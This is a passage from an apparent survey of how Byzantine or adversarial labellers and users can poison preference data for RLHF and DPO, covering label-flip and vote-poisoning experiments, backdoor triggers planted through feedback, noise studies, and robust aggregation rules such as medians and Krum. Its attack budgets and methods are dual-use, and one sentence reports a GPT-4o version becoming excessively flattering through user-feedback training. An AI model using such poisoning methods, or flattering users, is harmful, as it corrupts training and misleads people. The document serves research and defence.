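This condition doesn't depend on the total amount of data. If the data set grows tenfold but the mix of topics and the adversary's fraction stay the same, the attack works just as well. However, the condition treats topics as separate, and a real reward model generalizes across them. Honest comparisons on similar topics may therefore reduce the damage to the attacked topic, or the damage may spread to the similar topics.

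Honest disagreement makes a Byzantine operator hard to detect. Suppose each operator judges ten comparisons on each of ten topics, and an honest operator goes against the majority in about 27 of the 100. A Byzantine operator can reach the same total by going against the majority in all ten comparisons on the target topic and in only 17 of the other 90. An engineer who checks each topic separately might notice the ten out of ten, but an honest operator with a firm view on that topic could have the same record.

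Deliberately flipped labels are easy to hide in real comparison data, which already contains a lot of disagreement. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark disagreed with the reference judgement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a noise rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. More disagreement also means an adversary needs to flip fewer labels. If a topic splits 61 to 39, an adversary can reverse the majority with 12 flips in 100 instead of 24.

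### Between random and Byzantine

Most bad feedback is neither independent accidents nor a planned attack. In practice, the types differ in what happens as the learner collects more data.

Independent errors average out with enough labels, but errors that depend on the example are harder to remove. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that annotators who value emotional validation may prefer a comforting answer even when the true preference favours the other one, so the flip rate differs between comparisons. If the flip rate stays below one half on every pair, more labels on each pair still reveal the right order, but the estimated sizes of the gaps may stay wrong. Suppose people prefer the better answer 73% of the time on each of two questions, but labels flip 10% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. The observed figures are 68% and 55%. If engineers correct both using the average flip rate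 of 25%, they get 87% and 59%. More data would make this false difference look more certain.

A shared bias can push the flip rate above one half. If all operators overrate the longer answer by one point, and the shorter answer is actually better by half a point, only 38% of them choose the better one. A hundred comparisons leave some doubt about which answer people prefer, but ten thousand point clearly to the wrong one. This is an error floor, meaning error that remains however much data the learner collects. To get below it, the learner needs people without the bias or some outside check.

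In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), 60% and 55% of the human preferences contradicted the programmed reward on two data sets for a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. Such figures would be very unlikely if each preference had been flipped independently with a probability below one half. The people may have consistently misjudged the movements, or they may have cared about something that the programmed reward left out.

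A self-interested operator misreports only where doing so benefits it. Collecting more comparisons from the same operator reproduces the same bias, while adding operators with different interests may dilute it. A strategyproof rule would remove the incentive to misreport.

Whether more data helps against Byzantine operators depends on how many more labels they can corrupt as the dataset grows. If the corruption budget $C$ stays at 24 flips while the attacked topic grows from 100 comparisons to 1,000, the flips move the split only from 730–270 to 706–294, and the attack fails. If the operators keep supplying the same share of the labels, collecting more of the same data does not help.

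### When the adversary chooses

Statisticians distinguish adversaries by when they choose their corruptions. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, define an oblivious adversary as one that fixes its corruptions before anyone draws the sample. An adaptive adversary sees the whole sample before altering up to a given fraction of it.

An oblivious adversary is still far more dangerous than random noise. Its rule can depend on the topic and on what a label says, though the adversary must write it in advance. In the ten-topic example, it could pick one topic and flip each label that favours the better answer with 40% probability. Each label on that topic would then have a 44% chance of favouring the better answer, which would lose the vote almost nine times in ten. This takes about 29 flips on average. An adaptive adversary who saw the 73–27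 split would need only 24 and would be certain to succeed.

Blanc and Valiant proved that seeing the data gives an adversary only a limited advantage. Any learner that withstands an oblivious adversary can also withstand the corresponding adaptive one if it runs on a random part of a larger sample. The adversary can't know which items the learner will use, so it loses most of the benefit of choosing particular items to corrupt. The result covers adversaries who can change only labels and those who can change everything. They conclude that keeping a data set private doesn't make it much more robust.

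In Blanc and Valiant's general bound, the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so 1,000 comparisons could become a trillion, ignoring constants. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) proved that some increase is unavoidable, because testing the mean of a distribution can take more data against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one. Blanc and Valiant cite a version of this task in which the number of samples needed rises from $n$ to at least about $n^{4/3}$, or from 1,000 to 10,000.

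### Measurements of random noise

Reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise when judged by accuracy, the usual measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Accuracy was the share of 8,552 unaltered comparisons in which a model scored the preferred answer higher. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

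Halving every score would halve the gap without changing the ranking, so Wu also tested how well the reward models chose between answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the choice. The advantage over picking at random shrank as corruption rose, and at 50% corruption the chosen answers were no better than random picks. Yet the corrupted models' own scores for their choices kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so an engineer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

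*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance. Accuracy on the RewardBench test suite was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with 25% random label noise and 53.2% with entirely random labels. These noise rates are not directly comparable with Wu's, because a label replaced at random is still right about half the time. Accuracy fell most on difficult conversations and reasoning, and much less on questions about safety.

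Additional noise harms trained policies more as the noise rate approaches 50%. Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on summarisation and dialogue. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences, and the researchers corrupted 5% to 50% of them. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise.

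Policies trained on answer keys instead of human comparisons may be less tolerant of errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the key rose, with a measurable loss at 20% to 30% and no safe threshold. With half the answers wrong, every algorithm designed to improve on the standard one scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below the standard algorithm trained on clean data.

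### Does tolerating noise show robustness to attack?

Researchers commonly test robust methods by flipping a fixed proportion of labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol, meant to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations. A good result can be mistaken for evidence that the method would also resist an attack.

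A learner that withstands every possible set of 240 flipped labels also withstands 240 random flips, because an adversary could have chosen the same set. Failing a test with random flips therefore rules out robustness to attack, but passing it shows very little. In the ten-topic example, a learner that follows the majority on each topic still gets all ten right when 24% of the labels flip at random, because the labels on each topic still favor the right answer by about 62 to 38. An adversary who chooses which 240 labels to flip can reverse the majority on every topic.

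Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise in which the chance of a flip on any particular pair never rose above one half, so the better answer always remained the more likely winner. One type flipped labels uniformly, and the other two produced more errors on close calls. At the same rate, all three did similar harm, which suggested to them that the rate matters and the type does not. Their result does not extend to an adversary, which can flip every label on the pairs it chooses. In Wu's experiment, flipping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models.

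A successful attack can also barely change average accuracy. If honest labels split 73 to 27 on every topic, a learner that gets every topic right agrees with 73% of the test labels. If an attacker reverses the learner's answer on a topic that makes up 1% of the test, agreement falls to about 72.5%. The learner now gets that topic wrong every time, yet the drop is smaller than the one Wu measured after flipping 10% of the labels at random.

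According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, earlier work on robust preference training mainly addressed random noise or shifts in the distribution of preferences. To test these methods against an attack, someone who knows how the method works has to choose which labels to flip, and report the result for the worst-affected topic as well as the average.

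## How much damage have a few bad operators done in experiments?

In experiments, a few hundred bad votes or a few per cent of bad comparisons have changed a trained model's behaviour, sometimes without affecting its ordinary test scores. In this section, robustness means how little a model's behaviour changes under an attack with a given amount of bad feedback, which researchers measure rather than prove. A successful attack shows that a system is vulnerable, but a system that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a better-chosen one.

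The adversary's powers differ across the experiments. In some it can only relabel existing comparisons, and in others it can also write prompts and answers. In one study it can only enter prompts and vote on the responses, as any chatbot user can.

### One user's votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could teach a model a falsehood that it would then repeat to everyone. They invented an animal called a wag and simulated a user who wants the model to present it as real. This user cannot write the model's answers, but can prompt the model so that it sometimes states the falsehood, then vote for those answers. The attack works if the provider later trains the model on users' votes.

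Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 votes, 200 of them from the attacker. They used KTO, a method that learns from single votes instead of comparisons. They then asked the model two-option questions about wags. The share of questions on which it gave the false option the higher probability rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained an ordinary question about wags. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so an engineer who checked only that score would have missed the attack. When the attacker could also write the answers, the model preferred the false option 97% of the time.

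The attack also worked on real subjects. Hilel and colleagues used four false news items, including a report that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day. The model preferred the false version about a third of the time even without any bad votes, which they put down to the weakness of a 7-billion-parameter model. With 250 to 1,000 bad votes, it did so 75% to 87% of the time. In another test, the votes favoured code that skipped a security check. The model then preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, up from at most 3%, but this took 2,000 bad votes out of 5,000.

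These figures measure which of two supplied answers the model rates as more likely, but a user who asks an open question supplies no answers. A conference poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues reports results for both two-option questions and free text. The invented-animal attack succeeded 65% of the time on two-option questions but only 11% of the time in free text, and the false-news attack succeeded 86.7% and 8% of the time. A false market report in 8% of answers would still be serious in a widely used product. The insecure code appeared in both kinds of test.

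The 2026 conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects persist under DPO as well as KTO, so they don't depend on one training method. The 2025 version tested only one small model, two invented entities, four headlines and one security flaw. The poster reports that GPT-5 produced the attacker's sentence 43% of the time when prompted to, compared with 68% for Zephyr. Producing the sentence is only the first step of the attack. The second step depends on how a provider filters and uses its votes, which most providers don't disclose.

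### A handful of flipped labels

Yang and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also tested how easily an attacker can find which labels to flip. They used a public collection of human comparisons and a simple policy whose scores were linear in features from a frozen language model. They flipped seven comparisons chosen at random from a pool of 50 and made the resulting policy the attacker's target. They then ran their two attack algorithms to find flips that would produce that target.

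Both algorithms found the right seven labels to flip. The policy retrained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the target. The slower algorithm took 0.7 seconds and the faster one about 0.0001 seconds. For another target, which used ten flips from a pool of 401 comparisons, the faster algorithm did better when the comparisons were less alike.

Finding the flips therefore took little computation, at least for an attacker who knew the model's features. But Yang and colleagues built each target so that a handful of flips could reach it, so the experiment doesn't show that seven flips can make a model do whatever an attacker wants.

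A theoretical result seems to show the opposite. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest data set to impose a chosen policy. This attacker knows everything about the learner and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. Nika and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons the attacker must add. Yang and colleagues read these bounds as showing that the number grows in proportion to the size of the honest data set.

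The two results are compatible, partly because the targets differ. Nika and colleagues let the attacker choose a target policy far from anything the honest comparisons support, while seven flips were enough to reach the target in the experiment. For a fixed target, Yang and colleagues' lower bound also grows with the data, because doubling the data set with the same mix of comparisons doubles the honest comparisons' combined pull away from the target.

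Flipping an honest comparison also has more effect than adding a false one, because it removes the honest comparison too. Suppose 100 honest comparisons favour A over B by 73 to 27, and an attacker wants the reward model to score B higher by a given amount.

| Attacker's target | A's share of the comparisons must fall to | Flips needed | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ahead by 1 point | 27% | 46 | 170 |
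| B ahead by 3 points | 5% | 68 | about 1,440 |

The attacker needs so many additions because all 73 honest votes for A remain in the data. However, an attacker who writes new examples can choose a subject that has no honest comparisons, such as wags.

### Earlier attacks on preference data

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped labels so that a model would write longer answers but otherwise change little. This is a convenient test because length is easy to measure. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, repeated the attack on three models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, trained with DPO. They flipped 5% of the labels in each of two public data sets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping about 3,700 of roughly 74,000 labels made answers 25% to 44% longer. On HH-RLHF, flipping about 8,000 of roughly 161,000 made them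 55% to 163% longer, though the largest of these figures had a standard error of 55 percentage points.

Kusaka and colleagues also showed that an attacker can often succeed with fewer flips. A reward model that is linear in fixed features depends on the labels only through a few thousand numbers, so many different sets of flips lead to the same scores, and an attacker can pick the smallest set. In their experiments this saved 8% to 13% of the flips on the smaller data set and 20% to 30% on the larger one. The reduced attack was sometimes weaker, and for one model on HH-RLHF it increased length by 27% instead of 55%. On a third data set, with only 3,820 comparisons, the features outnumbered the training comparisons and the method saved no flips.

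In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Junlin Wu and colleagues (2025) flipped labels to make a reward model favour or reject a chosen outcome. In the most extreme case, they succeeded every time by flipping labels in 0.3% of the data. Kusaka and colleagues note that existing defences gave limited protection against these attacks.

Other attackers wrote part of the data themselves. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, put a secret word into some prompts and labelled the harmful answer as the better one. They wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would behave harmfully only when the secret word appeared and seem safe in ordinary use. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, made a model speak well or badly of a chosen subject by injecting comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original data.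 *PoisonBench* (2024) ran similar attacks on 21 models and found that larger models were not reliably more resistant.

The figures below measure different things, so a smaller number doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

| Study | Adversary's powers | Bad feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilel and colleagues, invented animal | Prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 votes | False option preferred 51–65% of the time, up from 5% |
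| Hilel and colleagues, false news | Prompts and votes | 1,000 votes added to 10,000 ordinary ones | False option preferred 73% of the time, up from 32% |
| Hilel and colleagues, insecure code | Prompts and votes | 2,000 of 5,000 votes | Insecure option preferred 53% of the time, up from 0–3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Relabels only | 7 flips from a pool of 50 | Reached a target built from 7 flips |
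| Kusaka and colleagues, repeating Wang and colleagues | Relabels only | 5% of comparisons | Answers 25–163% longer |
| Junlin Wu and colleagues | Relabels only | 0.3% in the most extreme case | Reward model always favoured the attacker's choice |
| Rando and Tramèr | Writes examples | About 5% of comparisons | Policy gave harmful answers after a secret word |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Writes examples | 1–5% of the original data | Model praised or criticised a chosen subject |
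| *PoisonBench* | Writes examples | Various shares | Larger models not reliably more resistant |

### Reward models and policies

Bad data can do a lot of damage to a reward model but little to the policy trained on it. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons made the reward model much worse at recognising harmful answers when the secret word was present. The backdoor reached the trained policy only when they corrupted about 5% of them.

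One reason is the penalty for moving away from the original model. In Rafailov and colleagues' formula, a score of $r$ multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ before rescaling, so a stronger penalty $\lambda$ weakens the effect of a false score. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer one time in 1,000, and a corrupted reward model scores it 3 points above all the others. The best policy then gives the bad answer 2% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1, 29% if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and practically 100% if $\lambda$ is 0.1. The reward model is equally wrong in all three cases, so an engineer can't predict how the policy will behave from the reward model's accuracy alone.

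Actual training may not find the best policy, which adds to the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues show that flipped labels shift the training of a linear reward model by fixed amounts, as in their simplified version of DPO. Their guarantees cover the reward model but not the policy, because the effect on the policy also depends on the optimiser, the penalty and the kinds of policy available.

The policy can also be more sensitive to bad feedback than the reward model. A reward model may be right about almost every pair in a test and badly wrong about a few unusual answers. Policy training searches for high-scoring answers, so it can find those few and teach the policy to produce them often.

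DPO has no separate reward model, so false comparisons act on the policy directly. An attacker can exploit this by ranking comparisons with a score computed from DPO itself and corrupting the most influential ones. This has poisoned models with a fraction of the data that random selection requires, and existing anomaly detection methods failed to catch the corrupted examples. However, Nika and colleagues' bounds suggest that when the attacker's target is far from the original model, DPO tends to stay closer to the original than RLHF does.

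### Does the share or the number matter?

A provider can dilute an attack by collecting more honest feedback if the damage depends on the share of feedback that is bad, but not if it depends on the number of bad pieces of feedback. In the second case, a determined individual can attack a system of any size. Most of the experiments can't show which matters because they vary the amount of bad feedback in a data set of fixed size.

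In their experiment with false news, Hilel and colleagues kept the number of bad votes at 1,000 and varied the number of ordinary ones. With 2,000 ordinary votes, the bad share was 33% and the model preferred the false version 85% of the time, 58 points more than after training on the ordinary votes alone. With 10,000 ordinary votes, the bad share was 9% and the model preferred the false version 73% of the time, an increase of 41 points. Using five times as many ordinary votes therefore reduced the effect by less than a third.

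The poster concludes that poisoning scales with the absolute volume of malicious feedback. The figures support a weaker claim, since the ordinary votes reduced the effect somewhat. Those votes had little chance to reduce it further, because they dealt with unrelated subjects and came from a general data set that Zephyr had already trained on. A real provider's honest users might have voted on the same news.

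The best-known evidence that the number of malicious documents matters comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other researchers reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a particular phrase. Roughly the same number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

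The pretraining result may not carry over to feedback. The trigger phrase was absent from the clean text, so adding more clean text did nothing to contradict the backdoor. Honest operators do contradict an attacker who lies about a question they also answer. In pretraining, the model also learns to imitate the malicious document, whereas a comparison only marks one answer as better than another, and the usual penalty limits how far the policy moves in response. Finally, 250 comparisons would be about 0.16% of the data in HH-RLHF, a far larger share than 250 documents make up in pretraining.

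Counting only the honest feedback on the subject the attacker targets is a plausible way to reconcile the evidence. Suppose an attacker casts 200 false votes on a subject that accounts for 1% of honest votes. With 10,000 honest votes in total, 100 concern that subject, and the attacker has a two-thirds majority. With 100,000, 1,000 concern it, and the attacker's share falls to a sixth. On a subject that no honest user raises, such as a secret trigger word chosen for that reason, the attacker has all the votes in both cases. The attacker's share of the total feedback therefore matters on subjects that honest operators also vote on, while the number of false votes matters on subjects they don't.

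Limiting how much each account can submit directly caps the number of bad contributions from that account. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts per account, which happens to equal the number of bad votes in the experiment with wags. Such a limit helps only if it is hard for one person to open many accounts.

### What the experiments simulated

In all of these experiments, the researchers edited existing data sets or generated the attacker's votes with a program, then trained a model on the result. None placed a human saboteur among working labellers, so the experiments show what the bad data would do, but not how easily somebody could get it into a real system.

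The label-flipping studies measure the effect of a corrupted fraction ε, and an equal Byzantine share β would often do less damage. Kusaka and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, which they chose from the whole data set. If 40 contractors share the work equally, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors might have done, two of them also supply 5% of the labels. But those two could choose only from their own work, so to corrupt 5% of the data they would have to reverse every answer they gave. That attack would be much less selective and more conspicuous. The attackers in the studies also knew more than most real operators would. Yang and colleagues' attacker had the model's features, and Kusaka and colleagues' attacker could read all the labels.

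The experiments also left out defences a company might have, such as screening tests for labellers, checks on their answers and filters on users' votes. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that providers' private filters may already block their attack, and say they contacted the major providers about it.

In other respects, a real saboteur might do more damage than the experiments did. Most of the studies corrupted a data set once, before training. A saboteur who stayed in the system could see how the model changed and adjust the next round of answers. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*.

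Users' votes can change a deployed model for everyone, even when those users aren't trying to sabotage it. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that learning from user feedback had unexpectedly helped make a version of GPT-4o excessively flattering.

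## How can a learner withstand a Byzantine minority?

A learner can limit the influence of a Byzantine minority by using an average that a few extreme reports cannot move far. If it knows which operator gave each label, it can do better by comparing operators. In this section, a learner is robust if its result stays close to what the honest operators' feedback alone would produce whenever fewer than half the operators are Byzantine.

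### Averages that resist a few liars

Suppose seven operators rate the same answer. Five are honest and report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The other two are Byzantine and both report −100. They pull the mean down to about −27.8, but the median is 1.0, which is close to every honest rating.

As in the meeting-place example, one liar can move the mean any distance. The median has a breakdown point of one half, so liars can't move it arbitrarily far unless they make up at least half of the operators. If the two Byzantine operators reported +100 instead, the median would move only from 1.0 to 1.1.

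A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest. Discarding two from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97. Discarding only one from each end leaves a −100, and the average is −19.2. The breakdown point therefore depends on how many reports the engineers trim, and they have to guess how many liars there are. If they guess too high, they discard more honest reports than they need to.

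Reports often contain several numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number separately, which can give odd results. Suppose three honest operators each divide a total weight of 1 among accuracy, clarity and tone, and each gives all of it to a different quality. Every quality gets one 1 and two 0s, so all three medians are 0. The geometric median avoids this by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, which here gives each quality a third. Its breakdown point is also one half.

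Liars can hide more easily when the reports are long. Suppose each report has 10,000 entries, the true value of each entry is 0, and honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An honest report is then about 100 away from the truth, since distance grows with the square root of the number of entries. A Byzantine report with +1 in every entry is also 100 away, and no single entry looks unusual. But the errors in an honest report largely cancel, so its entries add up to around 100 in either direction, while those in the Byzantine report add up to 10,000. If 20% of reports are like this, the coordinate-wise median moves by only 0.32 in each entry but by about 3,200 in total, so anything that depends on the total will be badly wrong.

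### Krum

Much of the research on these averages concerns distributed training, in which many computers propose updates to a shared model. Each proposal is a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to each of the model's parameters. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* introduced a rule called Krum to replace the usual averaging. (The original Krum was a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.)

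A simpler rule picks the proposal with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one Byzantine operator but not against two. Suppose one Byzantine operator in the opening example reports −100 and the other reports −15.8, which makes −15.8 the mean of all seven numbers. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances to the seven numbers, so the rule picks −15.8.

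Krum prevents this by ignoring distant proposals. If up to *b* of the *k* machines may be Byzantine, Krum scores each proposal by the sum of its squared distances to its *k* − *b* − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the proposal with the lowest score. With three neighbours, as in the example, a proposal of 1.0 scores 0.02 and the −15.8 scores about 840, so Krum picks 1.0. Krum can pick a Byzantine proposal only if it is close to honest ones, which limits the damage it can do.

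Krum's guarantee requires *k* to be greater than 2*b* + 2, so seven machines can include at most two bad ones. It also assumes that the honest machines draw their examples independently from the same data, and that their errors are small compared with the true gradient. With seven machines, two of them bad, and a model with 10,000 parameters, the gradient must be at least about 735 times as long as an honest machine's typical error in one parameter. Machines can reduce their errors by averaging over more examples, but gradients shrink as training approaches a solution, so the guarantee eventually stops applying.

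MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring proposals instead of keeping only one. Practitioners tend to prefer it, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They rate a rule by the largest possible squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest proposals. With *k* = 100 machines, of which *b* = 20 are bad, this worst-case ratio is between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for a MultiKrum that averages 80 proposals. No rule can guarantee a ratio below *b*/(*k* − 2*b*), which is a third here.

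Some error is unavoidable. Suppose that 80 machines report 0 and 20 report 1. If the 20 are Byzantine, the honest machines all agree and the answer must be 0. But the Byzantine machines could instead be 20 of those that reported 0, in which case the honest average is 0.25. A rule that answers 0 is right in the first case and off by 0.25 in the second. Relative to the variance of the honest proposals, the lower limit on the error is β/(1 − 2β), where β is the Byzantine share. This limit reaches 2 when β is 40% and grows without bound as β approaches one half. The error can still shrink if each honest machine becomes more accurate, because that reduces the variance.

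Krum also needs most of the proposals to be entirely honest. If the adversary can alter different entries in different machines' proposals, every proposal may contain a false entry. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that any rule that returns one of its inputs, as Krum does, fails against this adversary. A coordinate-wise median can still work if most of the values for each entry are honest.

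### Labels and gradients

An operator who compares two answers can only choose between them, so they have less power than a machine that can send any numbers. If the seven operators in the opening example had to use a scale from 0 to 2, the two liars could lower the mean only to 0.74.

The ordinary mean may be the better choice when bad participants can only supply false labels. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied machines that follow the training procedure correctly, though some have false labels. In one experiment, ten machines learned to recognise handwritten digits, and one had false labels. When the researchers spread the digits evenly among the machines, the mean was clearly less accurate than the resistant rules in the simplest model they trained. When each machine had examples of only one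 digit, the mean was the most accurate. Resistant rules reduce the influence of unusual proposals, and in that case every honest machine's proposal was unusual.

False labels can still do a lot of damage. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) substantially reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by flipping 5% of the labels. The attack could also harm systems that used a coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean. Their attacker knew the model's parameters throughout training. For the same number of flips, an attacker who could choose from more labels could do more damage than one who could flip a larger share of a smaller set, so operators who can alter only their own labels are at a disadvantage as attackers.

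In some systems, false data can do everything that false gradients can. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a kind of distributed learning in which each participant gets a personalised model. In the proof, the attacker creates the items as well as labelling them, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains. A contractor who judges assigned answers can't create items, but a user who writes their own prompts can do so in part.

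Engineers can also apply Krum or a trimmed mean to human feedback by computing a separate gradient from each operator's comparisons. This requires knowing which operator gave each comparison.

### The error floor for pooled data

If the learner has one pooled data set and no record of who supplied each example, some error remains however much data it collects. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li studied an adversary who gets to replace each example with probability ε. This adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the learner's internal state, and can choose both the item and its label. One situation they had in mind was a teacher who is occasionally wrong. They showed that no learner that picks its answers deterministically can guarantee an error rate below ε/(1 − ε). Angluin and Laird drew on an early version of this result when they contrasted random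 and malicious errors.

The argument again uses two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, ε is 20%, and one subject accounts for a quarter of all questions. The adversary replaces 2,000 examples, which leaves 8,000 honest ones, including 2,000 on that subject. All the replacements give the opposite verdict on the same subject. The learner now has 2,000 verdicts each way, and if it picks the wrong side, it will be wrong on 25% of future questions. Doubling the data doesn't help, because it doubles the number of verdicts on both sides.

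The floor rises to 2ε if the adversary can read all the examples before choosing which to corrupt. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced this model. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that a learner has a low error rate with high probability.) With ε at 20%, the adversary can pick a subject that makes up 40% of the data and reverse half of its labels. If that subject has 4,000 examples, 2,000 reversals leave equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

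Learners that make some choices at random can get below both floors, but they can't reduce the error to zero. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements, the slow method that works against random errors, also gets within a constant factor of the floors. They also found that letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt makes the problem essentially no harder for fast algorithms that must work on any mix of items. If a fast algorithm is designed for one known mix, however, the corruption it can tolerate may fall by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming that some standard cryptography is secure.

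### Comparing operators with one another

The error floor disappears if the learner knows who gave each label, fewer than half the operators are Byzantine, and each operator gives more and more labels. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* for an adversary who can replace everything the Byzantine operators submit.

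Suppose the 10,000 examples in the tied case came from 100 operators who each gave 100 labels. The 80 honest operators each gave about 25 labels on the disputed subject, while the 20 Byzantine operators each gave 100, all with the opposite verdict. The two sides are equal in the pooled data, but a learner that keeps each operator's record separate can see that 80 operators resemble one another and the other 20 resemble none of those 80.

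A more careful Byzantine operator would imitate the honest ones, but this limits the damage it can do. Suppose honest operators prefer A to B 73% of the time. If each of them gives 100 verdicts, chance spreads most of their tallies between 64% and 82%. A Byzantine operator can therefore report 64% without standing out, and if 20% of operators do this, they lower the average by 1.8 percentage points. If each operator gives 10,000 verdicts, most honest tallies fall between 72.1% and 73.9%, and the same 20% can lower the average by only 0.18 points if they want to blend in.

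Konstantinov and colleagues' learner applies the same idea to any set of prediction rules. It measures the distance between two operators as the largest difference in any rule's error rate between their data sets. It keeps the data from each operator who is within a certain distance of at least half the others, and trains on that data in the usual way. With enough data, the honest operators are all close to one another, and because they are a majority, the learner keeps all their data. It may also keep a Byzantine operator's data, but only if that operator is close to at least one honest operator, so the data can't distort the learner's estimate of any rule's error rate by much.

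With *k* operators who give *n* labels each, the learner's excess error is at most roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)kn}}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}.$$

Excess error is how much worse the learner predicts honest labels than the best rule available to it. The first term is the ordinary sampling error from the honest operators' labels, and the second is the damage the Byzantine operators can do. The formula omits constants and logarithms. With β = 0.2, it gives these figures.

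| Operators | Labels per operator | Sampling error | Byzantine damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.0031 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The table shows how the error shrinks, but the guarantee is much weaker than those figures suggest because the constants are large. With 100 operators and 95% confidence, the constants and logarithms raise the bound on excess error to about 0.86 for 100 labels per operator and 0.086 for 10,000, before adding anything for the complexity of the set of rules. Since error is measured from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.86 guarantees almost nothing. These are worst-case limits, though, and the learner may do much better in practice.

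Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, this learner doesn't need the number of bad operators as an input, as long as fewer than half are bad. If every operator is honest, β is zero and the bound becomes the ordinary one for *kn* honest labels. Honest operators also gain from pooling their data, even when some of the others are bad. By the simplified formula, an operator learning alone from 100 labels would have an error of about 0.1, more than three times the 0.031 in the table.

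The guarantee is weaker if the adversary can read everyone's labels before deciding which operators to corrupt. The second term then contains the fourth root of β instead of β, which more than triples it when β is 0.2. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this increase comes from their method of proof rather than from the problem itself. They also don't account for the amount of computation required. To measure the distance between two operators exactly, the learner has to search all the available rules, which would be impractical for a large reward model.

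### Pooling first and adding operators

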